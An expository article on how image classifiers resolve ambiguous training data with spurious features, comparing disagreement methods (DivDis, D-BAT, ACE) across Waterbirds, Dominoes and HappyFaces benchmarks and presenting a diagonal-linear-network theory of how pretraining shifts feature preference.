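# How pretraining changes which features models adopt from ambiguous training data

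## Ambiguous training data and pretrained networks

The labelled examples used to train an image classifier can fit more than one rule. For example, in a set of photographs labelled "waterbird" or "landbird", nearly all the gulls and pelicans might appear over water and nearly all the woodpeckers and sparrows in front of trees. A network could match the labels by telling the birds apart or by telling the backgrounds apart. Both rules are right on almost every photograph, so training that only compares predictions with labels does little or nothing to favour one over the other. The network still learns some rule, perhaps a blend of the two, but you can see which one it learned only when it classifies an unusual picture, such as a gull in a forest.

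*Ambiguous training data* are labelled examples that two or more different rules fit equally or almost equally well. For example, a model trained to classify birds in photos might be able to predict the label from either the bird or the background. The bird is the *core feature*, the one that the task's designers intend the model to use. The background is a *spurious feature*, which many papers call a shortcut, because it predicts the label in the training data but not in general. The pixels alone don't determine which feature is core and which is spurious. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) also used a version of a bird task in which the model had to predict the background, which made the bird the spurious feature.

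The problem also occurs in real datasets. Chest X-rays of patients with a collapsed lung often show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) note in *Diversify and Disambiguate* that a classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain. It will then do worse on patients who have not yet been treated, who are the ones it was meant to find.

### Complete and incomplete correlation

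A spurious correlation is *complete* if the spurious feature agrees with the label on every training example, and *incomplete* if there are exceptions, such as a few gulls standing in forests. Exceptions make the data less ambiguous. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) point out in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* that most work on spurious correlations assumes the incomplete case, because the usual remedies give extra weight to labelled exceptions, which don't exist when the correlation is complete.

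Lee and colleagues have a definition that makes the difference precise. Fix a source of data and a small tolerance ε, and collect every classifier f whose expected loss L(f) on that source is at most ε:

F_ε = { f : L(f) ≤ ε }

Let the loss be the error rate. Under complete correlation, a perfect bird rule and a perfect background rule both have error 0, so both belong to the set however small ε is. More photographs or a held-out validation set from the same source don't distinguish the two rules, because they agree on those photographs too. If 5% of the photographs are exceptions, the background rule has error 0.05 and drops out of the set once ε is below that.

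In the incomplete case, then, the labels strictly speaking favour the bird. But a large network can fit the exceptions in its training set and still fail on new ones. This happened to the networks that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) trained for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, which introduced the bird dataset known as Waterbirds.

*Disambiguating data* are examples on which the core and spurious features predict different labels. In the running example of Lee and colleagues, the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand. Their method first trains several classifiers that fit the training labels but disagree on other data. Once the method has produced an animal classifier and a ground classifier, the label of a single cow in the desert is enough to choose between them. Ordinary training produces only one classifier, and whoever trained it has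 to find out afterwards which rule it adopted.

Which rule a network adopts depends on its *inductive bias*, its preference among the functions that fit its data. Every learner has such a bias because infinitely many functions fit any finite set of examples, as Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) observe in *Learning Which Features Matter*. The bird photographs are special because two of those functions correspond to rules a person would recognise, so an experimenter can test for each. Warstadt and colleagues do this with sentences. They train a network on ambiguous data, then infer its preference from its predictions on disambiguating data.

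### Worst-group accuracy

An ordinary test score can give no indication of which feature a model has adopted. Sagawa and colleagues sort the images into groups, one for each combination of label and spurious feature, which makes four groups for the bird images. *Worst-group accuracy* is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst.

In a hypothetical test set of 5,000 photographs, one classifier uses only the background and identifies it correctly 98% of the time. Another uses only the bird and identifies it correctly 90% of the time, whatever the background.

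| Group | Images | Correct, background classifier | Correct, bird classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,500 | 3,430 (98%) | 3,150 (90%) |
| Waterbird on water | 1,350 | 1,323 (98%) | 1,215 (90%) |
| Landbird on water | 100 | 2 (2%) | 90 (90%) |
| Waterbird on land | 50 | 1 (2%) | 45 (90%) |
| All images | 5,000 | 4,756 (95.1%) | 4,500 (90%) |

The background classifier has higher average accuracy than the other classifier (95.1% versus 90%) but much lower worst-group accuracy (2% versus 90%). It misclassifies 147 of the 150 mismatched photographs, but these make up only 3% of the set, so the errors lower its average accuracy by about three percentage points.

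Accuracy is hard to measure precisely on small groups. With only 50 waterbirds on land, one photograph changes the group's accuracy by two percentage points. Sagawa and colleagues therefore split each kind of bird equally between the two backgrounds in their validation and test sets. To compute average accuracy, they weighted each group by its share of the training data.

A worst-group accuracy of 2% is easy to interpret, at least when the other groups score 98%, but 60% is much harder. The network may represent birds poorly, or it may represent them very well but weight the background too heavily. Distinguishing these possibilities requires examining the network's internals.

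### Backbone and last layer

A network can be divided into a backbone and a last layer. The *backbone* turns an input into a vector of numbers, called features. The *last layer* is a linear classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and predicts a label from the total.

In the simplest case the backbone delivers two numbers. The first, b, is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird. The other, g, is +1 for a water background and −1 for land. The last layer computes a score

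s = w_b · b + w_g · g

and predicts "waterbird" when s is positive. Under complete correlation b and g are equal on every training image, so s = (w_b + w_g) · b. The labels constrain only the sum of the weights. The pairs (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) produce identical scores on every training image and hence identical losses. On a mismatched image g = −b, and the score becomes (w_b − w_g) · b. There the prediction depends on the difference between the weights, which the training labels leave entirely open. Something else has to fix it, such as the starting weights, the training procedure, or how strongly the backbone expresses each feature. (Real features are not tidy ±1 values of equal size.)

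A network *trained from scratch* starts with random weights and has to build its features from the bird photographs alone. A *pretrained* network first learns a broad task with plentiful data, such as sorting the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, into categories. It is then *fine-tuned*, which means trained further on the task's own data, here the bird photographs. *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (Anguita, Locatello and colleagues, 2026) calls this two-stage pipeline a workhorse of modern deep learning. A pretrained network may already distinguish species, or kinds of scenery, before fine-tuning begins. The *salience* of a feature is how strongly and accessibly a representation expresses it, and so how readily a learner will use it. Pretraining can change the salience of the bird and of the background, though not necessarily equally.

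*Last-layer retraining* keeps the backbone fixed and refits only the final weights, usually on data where the spurious correlation does not hold. If this eliminates the errors, the backbone already represented the core feature.

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, use this idea to measure how much of the damage from skewed data lies in the last layer. They train one network on skewed data and another on clean data, and compare their error rates on a clean test set. Then they retrain the classifier on clean data on top of the skewed network's backbone. The damage, meaning the skewed network's extra error, splits exactly into a part that the new classifier removes and a part that remains. As a hypothetical example, suppose the clean network errs on 5% of images, the skewed one on 35%, and the skewed backbone with a retrained classifier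 on 12%. Of the 30 points of damage, 23 lay in the last layer and 7 in the backbone, which represented the core feature less well. This two-way split is a simplification, because when Tsoy and Konstantinov divided fine-tuned networks into six blocks, no single block accounted for the damage.

### What a linear probe shows

A *linear probe* is a linear classifier trained on a frozen backbone's features to test what can be read from them. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) describes the basic method, which is to fit a linear classifier to the features at some layer without letting its training change the network. If a probe for bird type does well, the features encode bird type in a form that a last layer could use.

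A probe can recover a feature that the network's own last layer does not use. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) treats this as a main limitation of the method, since researchers train the probe separately from the network's original task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) demonstrate the problem in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*. They trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the training data, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so that tense could not help with any decision. A probe still recovered tense from one network trained on this data with 82.8% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. It reached 82.9% on the same kind of network trained on an equal amount of unfiltered data.

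Most of that information came from pretraining. The networks started from pretrained word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In a companion experiment on the full training data, Ravichander and colleagues replaced those vectors with random ones, and the probe's accuracy on tense fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. The pretrained vectors had added tense to the representation whether or not the task required it. Finding a feature in a pretrained network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it.

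A probe can succeed even on an untrained network. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, used images of large letters drawn out of small letters. A linear classifier applied to an untrained image network identified either letter more than 60% of the time, against 4.3% for guessing. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain that this happens because a rich enough collection of random features represents almost any smooth quantity linearly. In their simulation with two hidden variables, a probe recovered both almost perfectly from a random network only about 100 units wide.

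They also ran the test in reverse, predicting the features from the variables. The two variables accounted for about 20% of the variation in the features of the random network, compared with 99% in a network trained to output the variables with a penalty on large weights. Ordinary probe accuracy was practically the same for both networks. This matters for salience because a probe can find a feature that makes up a tiny part of the representation, but a network that could use either of two features may well not use that one. Probe accuracy therefore needs a baseline, such as the same probe on an untrained network, and even then it is a poor measure of how readily a network will pick up a feature in training.

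Whether a representation contains the core feature is a separate question from whether the trained model uses it. A probe or last-layer retraining addresses the first question, but only the model's behaviour on disambiguating data, or a direct intervention on the features, can settle the second. A benchmark score often can't be used to distinguish a missing feature from an unused one. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks that scored 0% on their worst group, even though a linear classifier could still predict the core feature from the networks' features with high accuracy.

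### Claims from small networks

Much of what researchers believe about how networks resolve ambiguity comes from simplified settings. The best-known claim is that trained networks tend to rely on the feature that is easiest to learn, which is called *simplicity bias*. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, proved an extreme form of it for a randomly initialised network with one hidden layer, and also saw it in larger image models. Theorists have kept to simplified settings because they permit proofs. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, derive their results for linear networks before checking them on bigger ones. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026), the core feature is the XOR function, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The paper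 finds that the spurious feature competes with the core feature and eventually suppresses it.

Suppression of that kind is hard to reconcile with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that networks often learn the core feature well but weight it badly. Pretraining may explain part of the discrepancy, since their bird networks started from ImageNet weights. It can't explain all of it, because they report similar results on other datasets without pretraining.

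Most deployed models are pretrained, so the argument from simplicity needs restating for them. The feature that is easiest to learn from random weights may not be the easiest for a network whose backbone already separates hundreds of kinds of object. Pretraining could make the bird the easy feature, but it could also strengthen reliance on the background or introduce new shortcuts. Which of these happens, and how, has to be tested on particular networks and pairs of features.

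The answer also affects how to interpret benchmark scores. If small networks consistently classify a dataset's images by the background and a pretrained network classifies them by the bird, the pretrained network's better score may reflect only how salient birds are in its backbone. The score would then be a poor guide to how the same network handles a core feature that its pretraining never covered.

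## Image benchmarks in which two features fit the labels perfectly

Putting two pictures in one frame is an easy way to make image labels fully ambiguous. Each image in a *Dominoes* dataset has a handwritten digit above a harder picture, and in the training set each digit always appears with the same category of picture. Shah and colleagues introduced the format in 2020. They placed small digits from the MNIST dataset above small colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories. One class consists of zeros above cars and the other of ones above trucks. A network can fit all 50,000 training images by reading the digit, recognising the vehicle, or combining the two.

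### Simplicity bias in its extreme form

Earlier work on simplicity bias had left the word "simple" vague, so Shah and colleagues defined a feature's simplicity as the smallest number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs to reach the best accuracy possible with that feature. When a feature is a single number, one cut separates the classes if all the positive examples lie above zero and all the negative ones below it. If the two classes alternate in five bands along the number line, separating them takes four cuts.

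They then generated points with 50 coordinates, one of the one-cut kind and 49 of the five-band kind. Any one coordinate was enough to predict the label. To find out which ones a trained network used, they shuffled part of the input across the test examples, which removed its information about the label. Shuffling the one-cut coordinate reduced the network's accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the other 49 made no difference. The digit-and-vehicle images gave the same result. The networks used the digit, and their output didn't depend on whether the vehicle underneath was a car or a truck.

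The bias toward simple features does more than break ties between equally good features, so it can reduce accuracy even on ordinary test data. In another dataset, the networks relied on the one-cut coordinate even though it was noisy and allowed at most 95% accuracy, while the banded coordinates still allowed 100%. Averaging several networks didn't fix this, and neither did adversarial training, in which the training inputs include small perturbations chosen to cause errors.

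The definition applies exactly to the synthetic points. For photographs it is more of an analogy, because Shah and colleagues treated the digits as the one-cut coordinate without counting the pieces that a car-or-truck boundary needs. The definition also ignores the network, so a boundary has the same number of cuts whether the network starts from random weights or from weights pretrained on ImageNet. If pretraining changes which feature a network adopts, some other notion of difficulty has to explain it.

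### What a network can read before training

Hermann and Lampinen measure a feature's difficulty relative to a particular network. They made images that each had one of ten shapes, one of ten textures and one of ten colours. They then fitted linear probes to two untrained image networks with random weights, AlexNet and the deeper ResNet-50. Colour was the easiest feature to recover, then shape, then texture.

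Next they trained the networks on data in which two of these features both predicted the label perfectly. The trained networks represented colour better than shape, and shape better than texture, the same order the probes had found in the untrained networks. The less well represented feature was sometimes harder to recover than before training. For example, when colour and shape both predicted the label, a probe recovered shape less accurately from two of AlexNet's layers after training than from the same layers at random weights.

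Those results concern what the networks represented, but Hermann and Lampinen also tested what a network used, in a separate experiment with 32-bit strings. The first half of each string carried an easy feature, which a single linear layer can extract, and the second half carried a hard one, which requires an XOR computation. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time. A five-layer network relied on the hard feature when the easy one was a poor predictor, but had switched to the easy feature by the time it matched the label only 80% of the time. Here too, a probe could recover the easy feature better than the hard one from the untrained network.

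Hermann and Lampinen established this pattern for random weights, but one can also fit probes to a pretrained network before fine-tuning it. If the pattern carries over, a network whose pretraining has made vehicles easy to recover should be less likely to rely on the digit. They didn't run that experiment, but they do warn that pretraining may instead suppress a feature that a later task needs.

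### Features that a digit reader still contains

A network that does not use the vehicle might still represent it. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this on three versions of Dominoes. The top half was always a 0 or a 1. The bottom half, which determined the label, was a 7 or a 9 (MNIST-MNIST), a coat or a dress from Fashion-MNIST (MNIST-Fashion), or a car or a truck (MNIST-CIFAR). They trained ResNet-20, a small image network, from random weights for 500 epochs, with the top digit matching the label in 100%, 99% or 95% of the training images.

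When the two features were completely correlated, the network scored 0% on its worst group in all three versions. Other papers report the same failure as an accuracy of about 50%, because a network that reads only the digit is right on every matched image and wrong on every mismatched one, and a balanced test set contains equal numbers of both.

Kirichenko and colleagues then used balanced data to fit a linear classifier to the backbone's features. On MNIST-MNIST and MNIST-Fashion, the classifier recovered the core feature with high worst-group accuracy, even when the network's training data had the two features perfectly correlated. When 1% or 5% of the training examples broke the correlation, the classifier recovered the core feature on all three versions, almost as well as a network trained on the lower pictures alone.

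In a control experiment in their appendix, they trained a network on the top digits only, so that it never saw a lower half, and then fitted a new last layer on the full images. Accuracy was only 61.4% for the vehicles, but 92.1% for the clothes and 92.5% for the lower digits, so features learned by telling 0 from 1 are enough to tell coats from dresses quite well. At complete correlation, the networks that had seen both halves did clearly better than this control only on MNIST-MNIST, where they reached 99%. The successful probe for coats and dresses is therefore no evidence that the network learned anything about clothing from the ambiguous data.

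MNIST-CIFAR is the hard case. The small network didn't use the vehicle, and a probe could recover no more about the vehicle than digit features happen to provide. Refitting the last layer therefore can't do much. To find the vehicle rule, a method has to make the network learn new features.

### HappyFaces

The company Aligned AI built a benchmark, *HappyFaces*, around the same ambiguity with more natural pictures. Each image shows a smiling or unsmiling face with the word "HAPPY" or "SAD" written across it. In the labelled images, the word always matches the expression. An unlabelled set also contains mismatches, such as a smiling face marked "SAD". The task is to produce two classifiers, one for the word and one for the expression.

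This benchmark differs from most benchmarks for spurious correlations because neither feature is the correct one. Someone might want to detect emotions or read text, and the labelled images are compatible with both. Aligned AI proposed that an algorithm should work out both interpretations and then ask a person about one image whose word and expression disagree. If the test images are split evenly among the four combinations, two copies of the word classifier average 75%, since they get every word right and half the expressions. Only a score above 75% indicates that an algorithm has separated the two features.

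The correlation in HappyFaces is complete, while the one in the bird dataset Waterbirds is strong but has exceptions. One commenter on the release pointed out that filtering those exceptions out of Waterbirds would give an equally hard test with more natural images. Lee and colleagues had a dataset of this kind, Waterbirds-CC (for "complete correlation").

Another exchange was about whether an entrant could cheat by cropping the images so that one network receives only the word and another only the face. The objection was that cropping relies on a person's knowledge of which features matter, while the benchmark is supposed to test whether an algorithm can find them. A pretrained backbone raises a similar but less obvious problem if it can already distinguish written words or facial expressions before training on HappyFaces.

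### Methods that learn more than one rule

Three methods address this kind of task directly. Each trains several classifiers that agree on the labelled images but differ on unlabelled ones, where the two features indicate different labels. The methods use different definitions of a useful disagreement.

*DivDis* is the method of Lee and colleagues, whose cow-and-camel example illustrates the general idea. It gives one shared backbone several last layers, called heads. Every head has to fit the training labels. A second term in the loss is the mutual information between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled images, which is a measure of how much one prediction reveals about the other:

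L = Σ L_label(f_i) + λ₁ Σ MI(f_i, f_j) + λ₂ Σ L_reg(f_i)

The third term keeps a head from giving nearly all the unlabelled images the same label. Lee and colleagues chose mutual information over plain disagreement because a classifier and its exact opposite disagree on every image while using the same feature. Each one's output can be predicted from the other's, so their mutual information is high. A digit classifier and a vehicle classifier have no mutual information if digits and vehicles are paired at random in the unlabelled set.

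After training, DivDis chooses one head using labels for the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most. By default, it uses 16 labels to choose between two heads. In the completely correlated tasks, DivDis with four such labels did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

*D-BAT*, from Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, trains separate networks one after the other. The first gets ordinary training and will normally adopt the easier rule. The second fits the same labels but pays a penalty for agreeing with the first on the unlabelled images. If p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for each class, the penalty on one image is

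A = −log( p₁(0) · p₂(1) + p₁(1) · p₂(0) )

The expression in brackets is the chance that the two networks would give different answers if each answer were drawn from that network's own probabilities. When both networks give class 0 a probability of 0.99, this chance is about 0.02 and the penalty is 3.9. If the second network instead gives class 0 a probability of 0.01, the penalty falls to 0.02.

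Ordinary training got 50.0% on MNIST-CIFAR and 52.9% on MNIST-Fashion, both close to guessing. The better of the two D-BAT networks reached 73.3% and 94.8%, so the harder lower picture again gave the worse result. Accuracy on MNIST-CIFAR dropped to 58.0% when Pagliardini and colleagues replaced the cars and trucks in the unlabelled set with other CIFAR-10 categories such as frogs and cats. They note that a poor choice of unlabelled data can introduce a new shortcut, because the second network may learn to recognise which dataset an image comes from and disagree with the first network only on the unlabelled images.

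*ACE*, the newest of the three, comes from Daniels and colleagues, some of whom worked at Aligned AI. Like DivDis it usually puts two heads on a shared backbone, but it pushes the heads apart on only part of the unlabelled data. For each unlabelled image, it computes the probability that head 1 answers 0 and head 2 answers 1, and the probability of the reverse. It then takes the k images with the highest probability in each case and trains the heads as though those answers were correct:

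L_T = (1/k₀₁) Σ [ ℓ(0 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(1 | x, θ₂) ] + (1/k₁₀) Σ [ ℓ(1 | x, θ₁) + ℓ(0 | x, θ₂) ]

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, θ₁ and θ₂ are the parameters of the two classifiers, and each sum runs over its own top-k images. The heads therefore become more confident where they already disagree slightly, and no term pushes them to disagree on the remaining images. ACE sets k from an assumed lower limit on the share of unlabelled images that are mismatched. With batches of 64 unlabelled images and the limit split evenly between the two cases, k is 3 in each case for a limit of 10% and 16 for a limit of 50%. ACE raises the limit gradually from zero during training.

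### The mix rate

The *mix rate* is the share of unlabelled images on which the two rules give different answers. At a mix rate of 0, the unlabelled data are as ambiguous as the labelled data, so no method can use them to separate the rules. At a mix rate of 1, every zero sits above a truck and every one above a car.

Daniels and colleagues proved that the correct pair of classifiers minimizes each method's extra loss only under certain mix rates. D-BAT requires a rate of 1, since any image on which the correct pair agrees adds a penalty. DivDis requires the two features to be independent, which means a rate of 0.5 if each feature is evenly split. ACE only requires that its assumed lower limits don't exceed the true rates.

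They then compared the methods on six completely correlated datasets, at mix rates of 0.1, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The datasets were two Dominoes sets, a toy problem with points on a plane, a text task, a set of celebrity faces in which hair colour went with gender, and Waterbirds-CC. They scored each method by its average accuracy on both features, relative to ordinary training.

| Method | Mix rate at which the correct pair minimises the extra loss | Result in the comparison |
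|---|---|---|
| DivDis | Where the features are independent (0.5 if both are balanced) | Did best at 0.5, worse on either side |
| D-BAT | 1 | Did best at 1, with a low median at every rate |
| ACE, lower limit 0.1 | 0.1 or more | Led at 0.1, then lost accuracy as the rate rose |
| ACE, lower limit 0.5 | 0.5 or more | Led from 0.5 upwards, poor below that |

ACE therefore tolerates a wider range of mix rates but still needs a sensible guess, because a limit that is too low reduces accuracy at high mix rates even though it satisfies the theorem. Daniels and colleagues suggest trying several limits and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. This gave a very strong signal on the synthetic images and a moderate one on the realistic ones. However, they set the cut-off for "noticeably" knowing the test results, so it needs testing on new data.

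One explanation for D-BAT's low median is that the first network may learn a blend of the two features when they are about equally easy. D-BAT works if the first network adopts one clean rule and leaves the other for the second, but the opposite of a blend is another blend. A result on ordinary Waterbirds, which includes a few images whose background doesn't match the bird, supports this. When both networks trained on bird labels, D-BAT averaged 60.2% on the birds. When Daniels and colleagues trained the first network on background labels instead, the average rose to 89.6%. This could matter for pretrained networks. If pretraining makes the core feature about as salient as the spurious one, it would help ordinary training but remove the clean first rule that D-BAT depends on.

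### Small networks and pretrained ones under the same benchmark names

The networks used in these experiments varied with the dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues used a randomly initialised ResNet-20 for Dominoes but an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 for Waterbirds. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) also varied the network by dataset in their study of DivDis and D-BAT, *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (OOD means "out-of-distribution", or unlike the training data). For MNIST-CIFAR and MNIST-Fashion they trained LeNet, a 1990s design that here has two convolutional and three linear layers. For Waterbirds-CC and Office-Home (household objects in 65 categories), their standard network was a ResNet-50. They also report that the original DivDis and D-BAT papers used a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet labels.

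Pagliardini and colleagues pointed out that a method that keeps a pretrained encoder fixed can use only the features the encoder extracts, so it can't recover anything lost in pretraining. D-BAT avoids the fixed encoder by training the whole network, but a network initialized with ImageNet weights still starts with the features learned from ImageNet.

ACE is an exception, because Daniels and colleagues list a ResNet-50 for all their image datasets, including the Dominoes ones. They used BERT, a pretrained language model, for text and a network with two small hidden layers for the points on a plane. They don't say whether the ResNet-50 started from ImageNet weights, but it very probably did. They trained for only five epochs, and on ordinary Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 labelled training photographs, ACE with a limit of 0.5 classified 92.8% of the birds correctly overall and 70.9%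 in the worst group. A ResNet-50 would be unlikely to learn that much about birds from scratch so quickly.

An MNIST-CIFAR score for ACE is hard to compare with one from a LeNet experiment. Both use the same digits and vehicles, but the two networks differ greatly in size and probably also in what they could recognise before training.

### Changing the backbone and keeping the method

Benoit and colleagues measured the effect of pretraining by running D-BAT and DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds with a ResNet-50, once from random weights and once from ImageNet weights. Starting from ImageNet weights raised worst-group accuracy from 25.3% to 59.1% for D-BAT and from 28.9% to 81.3% for DivDis.

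The unpretrained networks also found coherent rules, but these rules classified birds badly. Benoit and colleagues measured coherence with an *agreement score*. They took the labels that a classifier assigned to a set of images, trained two new networks on those labels from different random starting points, and counted how often the two agreed on new images. A high score means that networks of that type learn the rule consistently. A random labelling scored 0.55 and the true bird labels scored 0.84. The rules that DivDis and D-BAT found scored between 0.86 and 0.91, with or without pretraining.

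A wider range of backbones was tested on Waterbirds-CC, whose labelled images contain no exceptions. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent for most of them. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a different architecture from ResNet-50. "Self-supervised" means the network learned from the ImageNet pictures without their labels, and the names in brackets are the training methods.

| Backbone and pretraining | Ordinary training | D-BAT, second network | DivDis, better head |
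|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, none | 8.6 | 15.0 | 25.0 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (SwAV) | 7.0 | 22.6 | 20.4 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (SimCLRv2) | 9.2 | 15.4 | 22.5 |
| ResNet-50, self-supervised (MoCo-v2) | 35.6 | 36.1 | 49.4 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet labels | 30.1 | 67.7 | 70.5 |
| ViT-B/16, none | 13.5 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| ViT-B/16, self-supervised (MAE) | 11.9 | 55.5 | 38.9 |
| ViT-B/16, self-supervised (DINO) | 9.2 | 47.6 | 11.2 |
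| ViT-B/16, ImageNet labels | 33.1 | 57.2 | 22.7 |

Consider the first and fifth rows, which have the same architecture. Pretraining on ImageNet labels without any disagreement method adds 21.5 points. DivDis without pretraining adds 16.4. If the two effects simply added up, the combination would gain about 38 points, but it gains 62. D-BAT adds only 6.4 points without pretraining, and yet the combination gains 59. So the backbone doesn't do all the work, since ordinary training with the best ResNet-50 in the table still fails on most images in its worst group. The disagreement loss becomes useful mainly when the backbone already offers a good second rule to find. (Each figure averages three runs, some of which varied widely, and worst-group accuracy is a jumpy measure, so the exact sums deserve little weight.)

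Not every kind of pretraining is enough, either. SwAV and SimCLRv2 used the same architecture and pictures as the fifth row, but they were pretrained without labels, and with DivDis they did no better than random weights. One plausible reason is that ImageNet has categories for many bird species, so a network trained to predict them has to tell birds apart in detail, while a self-supervised network can meet its objective with other features. The Office-Home results fit the view that how well a backbone's features match the task matters more than its overall quality. The vision transformer pretrained on labels was the best backbone there for both methods, with 79.2% for D-BAT and 70.7% for DivDis, but on Waterbirds-CC it gave DivDis only 22.7%. ImageNet accuracy didn't predict which backbone would do best, since the MAE transformer had the highest of the pretrained models but was far from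 the best on either dataset.

The choice of backbone can also reverse which method performs better, so a comparison on one backbone does not establish which disagreement loss is better in general. DivDis leads D-BAT by 13 points with MoCo-v2 features, but D-BAT leads by more than 30 with the label-pretrained transformer. The two perform about equally with the label-pretrained ResNet-50, which both original papers used.

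### Disagreement needs a bias to work with

Benoit and colleagues found that learning more classifiers, which could in theory make up for a poor backbone by raising the chance that one of them is right, hardly changed accuracy. They tried up to five with backbones that came second in their comparison. DivDis with MoCo-v2 features scored 49.4% with two heads and 48.4% with five.

They also proved that training many diverse classifiers doesn't guarantee that one will be accurate. For a set of n unlabelled images, with n a power of two, there are 2n − 1 classifiers that pairwise agree on at most half of the images and are each right on at most half of them. For example, if two images both have the true label 0, the three classifiers that answer (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) differ from each other on at least one image, and none gets more than one image right. Requiring classifiers to differ prevents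 them from all giving the same answer, but it doesn't favour the answer a person has in mind. That preference has to come from the architecture, the pretraining or the choice of unlabelled data.

Another experiment by Benoit and colleagues shows how closely the choices of architecture and unlabelled data interact. They divided the CIFAR-10 categories into two classes and looked for two odd rules for labelling the images, one that a plain multilayer network learns readily and one that suits a ResNet-18. They kept only training images on which both rules agreed with the true labels, then ran D-BAT with the same labelled data and two different unlabelled sets. In the first set, the true labels were always the opposite of the plain network's rule and unrelated to the ResNet's. The plain network scored 89.2% and the ResNet 56.7%. In the second set, the roles of the two rules were swapped, and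 the plain network scored 55.4% and the ResNet 77.0%. Because the data were designed to produce this reversal, the result is little evidence of how often one happens by chance, but it does show that a D-BAT score depends on the architecture and unlabelled data as well as the method.

A Dominoes or Waterbirds-CC score therefore measures different things depending on where training starts. With a small network trained from random weights, MNIST-CIFAR mainly tests whether a method can make the network learn a feature that ordinary training leaves out. D-BAT's 73.3% is a real achievement on that test, because a backbone that has learned only digit features supports about 61%. With a backbone that already separates cars from trucks, the same images would mostly test whether the method can find and select an existing feature. That task is probably easier, but perhaps more relevant now that most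 deployed models are pretrained.

In the HappyFaces discussion, a commenter suggested sorting the unlabelled images into four clusters instead of using a disagreement loss. The labelled images would identify two of the clusters, smiling faces with "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces with "SAD". If each label then gets one of the two remaining clusters, the only possible assignments are the word rule and the expression rule. This would solve the benchmark with hardly any method if the backbone already separates the four combinations. With a fixed backbone that doesn't represent expressions, neither clustering nor a disagreement loss on the last layer could recover them. To credit a method with the result, an experimenter would at least have to run ordinary training and a linear probe on the same backbone, then repeat the comparison on a backbone with different pretraining.

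## A solvable model of how pretraining changes feature preference

When bird and background are completely correlated, the labels fix only the sum of the two weights in the score w_b · b + w_g · g, so something else must determine how the network divides that sum between them. Anguita and colleagues study a network simple enough to calculate this division exactly, including how pretraining affects it.

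Their model is a *diagonal linear network*. It has one hidden layer, and each input feature has its own hidden unit, so features never mix. A feature passes through a hidden weight w on its way into the unit and an output weight v on its way out, and its total weight in the prediction is the product of the two. Each feature actually has two such pathways, one that adds to the prediction and one that subtracts from it, which lets the network start with an output of zero without getting stuck there. The network computes

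f(x) = Σ β_d x_d, where β_d = v_d⁺ w_d⁺ − v_d⁻ w_d⁻

This model computes the same function of its inputs as ordinary linear regression, but it trains differently. Gradient descent changes w in proportion to v and v in proportion to w, so their product changes at a rate proportional to w² + v². The model therefore learns a feature with large weights faster than one with small weights, and pretraining can leave some features with much larger weights than others.

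### Pretraining, a partial reset and fine-tuning

Every feature starts pretraining with the same weights, described by their absolute scale, c = w² + v², and their relative scale, λ = (w² − v²)/c. The relative scale lies between −1 and 1 and is positive when the hidden weights w are larger than the output weights v. The network then trains on the pretraining task until its error is zero, and p_d is the total weight of feature d at that point.

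Before fine-tuning, Anguita and colleagues partly reset the network. They give both pathways of a feature the same hidden weight, the sum of the two hidden weights from pretraining, and they set every output weight to the same value γ. The pathways then cancel, so the output is zero for every input. The hidden weights still differ between features because they are larger for features that the pretraining task used. Fine-tuning then trains both layers on the new task, again until the error is zero.

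This is roughly like putting a new last layer on a pretrained backbone. The hidden weights correspond to the backbone, and the size of a feature's hidden weight represents the feature's salience.

### The penalty that decides between solutions

Many different sets of weights can fit the fine-tuning data perfectly. Theorem 4.1 identifies the one that training reaches, assuming squared error and gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps). It is the set with the smallest total penalty Σ q_k(β_d), where each feature has its own constant k = k_d and

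q_k(z) = (√k / 4) · [ 1 − √(1 + 4z²/k) + (2z/√k) · arcsinh(2z/√k) ]

Here z is the feature's weight after fine-tuning, and arcsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine, which is close to its argument for small values and grows like a logarithm for large ones. The penalty comes from how gradient descent moves the two layers, not from a term added to the loss.

Pretraining enters only through the constant:

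k_d = [ 2c(1 + λ)(1 + √(1 + (p_d/c)²)) + 2γ² ]²

Here c is the initial scale, λ is the relative scale, p_d is the feature's pretraining weight, and γ is the reset value of the output weights. The quantity √k_d is the sum of the squares of the feature's four weights when fine-tuning begins, so it measures how fast the model starts to learn the feature.

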